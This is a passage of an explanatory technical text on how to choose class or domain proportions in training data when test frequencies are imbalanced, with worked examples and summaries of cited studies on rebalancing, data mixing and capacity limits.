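The best training class sizes are proportional to the test frequencies raised to the power 1/(1+β). This exponent is below 1, so the best training set is more balanced than the test set. With β = 1, for example, class sizes are proportional to the square root of the test frequencies. If the test set follows a Zipf distribution with exponent s, the best training set follows one with exponent s/(1+β).

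Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, illustrate the rule with an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3:1, so with β = 1 a student should spend 75% of the time on European history and 25% on Chinese history. The table gives the losses for three training mixes, each divided by N:

| Training mix | Loss from common class | Loss from rare class | Frequency-weighted loss | Class-balanced loss |
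|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 (matched) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 75/25 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 50/50 (uniform) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |

The 75/25 mix reaches any given frequency-weighted loss with 20% fewer examples than the matched mix. Any common-class share between about 65% and 83% gives a loss within 5% of the lowest.

The gain is larger with many classes. For the 1,000-class example with s = 1, the rule gives a training exponent of 0.5, the same as square-root sampling, so the 68 most common classes give up examples to the other 932. The losses, again divided by N, are:

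| Training distribution | Frequency-weighted loss | Class-balanced loss |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 (matched) | 1,000 | 3,747 |
| s = 0.5 | 510 | 1,304 |
| s = 0 (uniform) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Matched and uniform training tie on frequency-weighted loss in both examples because, with β = 1, each gives a loss of K/N for any test distribution. For class-balanced loss, every p_k is 1/K, so equal class sizes are best for any β. The square-root mix is a reasonable compromise between the two measures. Its frequency-weighted loss is half that of matched or uniform training, and its class-balanced loss is 30% above the minimum, compared with nearly four times the minimum for matched training.

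### How quickly loss falls with more data

The value β = 1 is common in simple statistical problems such as linear regression, but neural networks often learn more slowly. The table shows the effect on frequency-weighted loss in the 1,000-class example:

| β | Best training exponent | Best loss / matched loss | Uniform loss / matched loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 51% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 86% | 140% |
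| 0.1 | 0.91 | 99.8% | 116% |

When β is small, matched training is almost optimal and uniform training is clearly worse. Whether rebalancing helps at natural frequencies therefore depends on β, which few studies of imbalance report.

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) had earlier derived the same rule for groups within a population and measured the exponents. In a task built from CIFAR-10 images, where the network had to tell things that move through the air from things that move on land, β was 0.47 for animals and 0.54 for vehicles. On skin-lesion images, book reviews, online-course records and census data, β ranged from about 0.02 to 0.21. These estimates are rough because quite different curves can fit the same data.

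They also varied each group's share of a fixed-size training set. The average loss changed little in the middle of the range, as expected from the broad optimum, but each group's loss could change considerably. In the CIFAR-10 task, the average loss rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. A moderate shift towards the rare group can therefore lower that group's loss without raising the average much.

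### General results in *Shift is Good*

Medvedev and colleagues analysed a more flexible loss curve, A_k/(n_k^(β_k) + B_k), with β_k between 0 and 1. The constant A_k measures how hard class k is, and B_k keeps the loss finite when the class has no examples. They proved two results for large N:

- If all classes have the same β, the best n_k is proportional to (p_k A_k)^(1/(1+β)). The best mix lowers the loss by a constant factor but doesn't change how fast it falls as N grows.
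- If the exponents differ, the classes with the smallest exponent eventually take almost all the data. For instance, a class with β = 1 that competes with a class with β = 0.5 gets a share proportional to N^(−1/4).

The saving can be substantial even when β is small, if there are many rare classes. In one of their examples, β is 0.28, one class makes up 70% of the test set, and 99 others share the rest. They put the saving at about 25% of the training examples, although their exact formula gives about 20%. As the number of rare classes grows, the saving approaches 70%, because nearly all the loss then comes from the rare classes and the 70% of the data used for the common class in matched training has little effect.

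The gain is larger still for pure memorisation, in which one example is enough to learn a class. If the test frequencies follow Zipf's law with s above 1 and there are at least as many classes as examples, up to a constant factor, the error falls as:

- N^(−(s−1)/s) with matched training, the rate in Hutter's model
- N^(−(s−1)) with the best training mix

When the training set has the same class proportions as the test set, most of its examples come from classes that the learner already knows. A flatter mix can cover a number of classes proportional to N, the number of training examples. At a Zipf exponent of s = 1.5, halving the error takes four times as much data with the best mix, compared with eight times as much with matched proportions.

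Medvedev and colleagues also proved that for almost every test distribution, some training mix with different class proportions gives a lower test loss than the matched mix. The theorem requires at least three classes that don't affect one another, and at least one class whose loss changes with the number of examples. Exceptions exist, such as equally common classes with identical learning curves, but a test distribution chosen at random has zero probability of being one.

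The proof shows that matched training could be best for every test distribution only if each class's loss fell with the logarithm of its share of the training data. The loss would then be infinite for a class with no examples, but real losses are finite. The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement from a different mix is, and with β = 0.1 it can be negligible. It also doesn't establish that the better mix is flatter than the test set.

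*Mismatched training and test distributions can outperform matched ones* (2015) reported benefits from mismatched data for fixed learning methods, but the mismatch might only have compensated for a poor method. Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, allowed the best efficient method for each training distribution and still found cases in which matched training fails. The proof assumes, as modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

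In one construction, a hidden key determines the correct answer for every input, and the answers to a few special inputs reveal the key. These inputs are so rare in the test distribution that a training set with the same proportions almost never includes them, yet training on them alone is enough to determine every answer. The construction is artificial, but it shows that a rare example can lower test loss far more than its frequency suggests.

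### Chains of skills

Medvedev and colleagues tested their prediction on a transformer with about 50 million parameters. They created 100,000 skills, each a random function that turns one digit into another. A test problem gives a starting digit and a list of skills to apply in order, and the model writes out every intermediate result. Skill frequencies follow a power law with exponent 1.5, slightly flattened for the most common skills.

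If each step succeeds independently, accuracy on a chain of m skills is about a^m, where a is the average accuracy per skill, weighted by frequency. Maximising a is the same problem as minimising frequency-weighted loss over separate classes, so a flatter mix of skills should help. The researchers compared training on matched problems alone with a mixture in which 30% of the training sequences contained single-skill exercises, with all skills equally common. The table shows how much text each needed to reach the same error, averaged over five runs:

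| Skills per test problem | Error reached | Matched training | With uniform exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5% | 4.1 billion tokens | 1.7 billion tokens |
| 30 | 12% | 4.1 billion tokens | 1.6 billion tokens |
| 50 | 13% | 3.8 billion tokens | 1.8 billion tokens |

The mixture needed less than half as much text in every case. However, the exercises differed from the test problems in format as well as in skill frequencies. A chained problem names every skill twice, once in the question and once in the worked answer, so the short exercises fit more practice into the same number of tokens. Training on single-skill exercises at the natural frequencies would show how much of the gain came from the flatter distribution.

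### Very small budgets

The basic rule never drops a class, because n_k^(−β) becomes infinite as n_k approaches zero. With a finite starting loss, the answer for small budgets can reverse. Suppose the loss on each class is 1/(n_k + 5), so that five examples halve it. The same reasoning as before makes n_k + 5 proportional to √p_k, unless that would make n_k negative. For the 90/10 test set:

- With 10 examples, all of them should come from the common class.
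- With about 17 examples, the best mix is 90/10, the same as the test set.
- With 100 examples, it is about 78/22, and it approaches 75/25 as the budget grows.

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, found a similar reversal for a learner that masters a class the first time it appears. Training draws D examples at random, with a probability r_k for class k that the experimenter can choose. The expected accuracy is

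p_1[1 − (1 − r_1)^D] + p_2[1 − (1 − r_2)^D] + … + p_K[1 − (1 − r_K)^D]

At the best mix, p_k(1 − r_k)^(D−1) is equal for all the classes that training includes. The table gives Novikov's results for four classes that make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the test set:

| Examples | Best training shares | Accuracy, matched | Accuracy, uniform | Accuracy, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0%, 0% | 57.5% | 43.8% | 61.3% |
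| 5 | 42.7%, 34.8%, 22.5%, 0% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.2% |
| 20 | 28.9%, 27.0%, 24.3%, 19.8% | 97.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

With two examples, the best mix is more skewed than the test set, and with 20 it is almost uniform. In the 1,000-class example, Novikov's formula assigns no examples to the rarest class until the training set has about 1,000 examples, an average of one per class.

Novikov concludes that, on a limited budget, ignoring the rarest classes is better than giving each of them a few examples. Part of this result comes from drawing examples at random, which produces duplicates. An experimenter who could choose exact numbers would reach 80% accuracy with one example from each of the two most common classes, or 100% with four examples in total. With fewer than four, dropping the rarest classes would still make sense, but giving extra weight to the most common class would not.

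### Competition for model capacity

This section has so far considered only limits on data. Language model researchers study a similar question, which is how much to train on each domain, or source of text, such as books, code and Wikipedia. A model may also be too small to learn everything in every domain, and this changes the best mix.

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, extended the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues to several domains. Each domain has its own long tail of specialised skills, and the model divides a fixed capacity among them. If domain i has training share h_i and receives capacity x_i, training minimises

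h_1 c_1 x_1^(−b_1) + h_2 c_2 x_2^(−b_2) + … + h_K c_K x_K^(−b_K)

The test loss has the same form, with the test weights in place of h_i. Training with the test weights therefore gives the lowest test loss, because the model is then trained to minimise that same loss.

In the exam example, with c = b = 1 and 90/10 data, the model uses 75% of its capacity for the common domain and 25% for the rare one without any correction, which is the best split. Changing the data to 75/25 shifts the capacity split to about 63/37 and raises the loss by 6%.

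Dai and Zheng point out that the best mixes in practice often differ from the test weights, which capacity alone can't explain. They therefore added a term for limited data:

loss on domain i = c_i x_i^(−b_i) + A_i (D h_i)^(−a_i) + E_i

D is the total amount of training data and E_i is the loss that no model can remove. The new term shifts the mix toward domains that are harder to learn. When capacity is plentiful and data are scarce, this term dominates and the basic rule applies again. In the opposite case, the best mix approaches the test weights.

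They fitted the formula to 64 language models, each with a billion parameters and trained on a different mixture of 17 domains. Its average error on held-out mixtures was 1.5%, compared with 2.1% for the capacity term alone and 2.2% for the best earlier formula. In three tests with smaller models and equally weighted domains, the mixture chosen with the formula gave lower perplexity than a uniform mixture and those chosen with earlier formulas.

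The best mix can also change with model size. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, trained models of three sizes on mathematics and general knowledge. Moving from the smallest to the largest model lowered the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as moving from the smallest to the middle one, and the loss on general knowledge 4.3 times as much. They infer that larger models divide their capacity differently, so a mixture chosen with a small model may not suit a large one.

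When a model's capacity is limited, extra examples can also make little difference until their share of the training data passes a threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with biographies of 320,000 fictional people. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% or less of the training text, but its accuracy rose steadily once their share passed 30%. At a share of 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times in training.

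They explain that below the threshold, the model lowers its average loss more by using its capacity for web text than by storing the facts. A small increase in the share of rare data may therefore have no effect, whereas the basic rule assumes a smooth curve. Training on a random subset of the biographies helped because each remaining fact appeared more often. As in Novikov's model, learning some rare items was better than spreading the examples over all of them, though here the scarce resource was capacity.

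### Repetition, difficulty and transfer

The basic rule assumes that every training example is distinct, but oversampling repeats examples. Suppose a dataset has N examples split 90/10, and a network trains on N draws from it split 75/25. If the network learns nothing from repeats, the rare class still has only 0.1N useful examples, while the common class has 0.75N instead of 0.9N. The loss is then 2.2/N, which is higher than the 2/N from training on the original data.

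A few repeats usually help. *LinMix* (2026), a paper on mixtures of text sources, describes diminishing returns after a few passes over the same data and cites earlier work that sets a limit of four. In the 1,000-class example, one epoch of square-root sampling keeps the rarest class just within that limit, while balanced sampling exceeds it. Training for 100 epochs exceeds the limit under any sampling rule, and image networks can then overfit the repeated images. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, oversampling and reweighting helped most when a group made up a very small share of the training data, but they helped less than collecting data in the right proportions.

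Differences in difficulty can make the best mix more even or more skewed. With β = 1, n_k is proportional to √(p_k A_k). In the exam example, if the rare topic is nine times as hard as the common one, it is best to study both for equal time. If the common topic is nine times as hard, the best mix is 90/10. If it is more than nine times as hard, the best mix is more skewed than the exam.

Whether transfer between classes changes the best proportions depends on its form. Rolf et al. and Medvedev et al. both consider a loss with an extra term that depends only on the total number of examples. This term is the same for every mix, so it leaves the best proportions unchanged. One-way transfer does change them. Suppose each common example is worth 0.2 of a rare example to the rare class, while rare examples don't help the common class. The best mix is then about 91% common and 9% rare examples,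 close to the test set. If each common example is worth 0.3, the best training set contains no rare examples.

These constants are hard to estimate in advance. Rolf and colleagues fitted learning curves to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews from two genres, then calculated the mix that would minimise the higher of the two genres' losses. For a new training set of 20,000 reviews, the calculated share of one genre ranged from 0.005% to 14% across ten pilot samples. On average, the calculated mixes still gave better results than equal shares or natural proportions.

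### Why studies favour different mixes

Most studies that favour uniform training data measure class-balanced performance. If the classes are equally difficult, training on equal numbers of distinct examples from each class is best for this measure. For example, Feuer and Hegde's balanced mixture had the highest accuracy in their comparison. Such results don't imply that uniform training is best when the test data follow the natural class frequencies.

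Matched data do well when the test has the same frequencies as the source and loss falls slowly, when capacity is the main constraint, or when one model has to compromise between domains. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a single linear classifier trained on two domains with different labelling rules. Giving more data to the harder domain helped at small budgets, but the advantage disappeared as the budget grew, and the matched mix gave the best final result. This is consistent with the basic rule, whose advantage in the exam example is 0.4/N and so also shrinks to zero as N grows.

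In their language-model experiment, the test gave seven domains equal weight, so uniform training matched the test proportions. It reached an average perplexity of 19.71, and five methods for optimising the mixture reached between 19.66 and 20.17. The best method improved on uniform training by less than the variation between runs. Dai and Zheng did improve on uniform mixtures with an equally weighted test, so the size of the gain probably depends on the budget and the domains.

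*Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026) gives similar evidence from models that predict the forces between atoms. At a fixed budget, sampling methods that under-represented the chemistry of the test set tended to do worse than random sampling. Random sampling was hard to beat partly because it drew training and test data from the same source. The study didn't separate the effect of mismatched proportions from that of lack of coverage, and lack of coverage can be far more harmful.

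Skewed data can be best when the budget is too small to cover every class, when common classes are much harder, or when common examples teach something that rare classes also need. The last case covers the experiments in which skewed training beat uniform training on a uniform test. Those networks first had to learn a shared skill, so the loss on one class depended on examples of others. A flatter mix was better suited to the skill chains of Medvedev and colleagues, where the worked answers gave direct feedback on every skill and the remaining task was mostly to memorise 100,000 separate functions.
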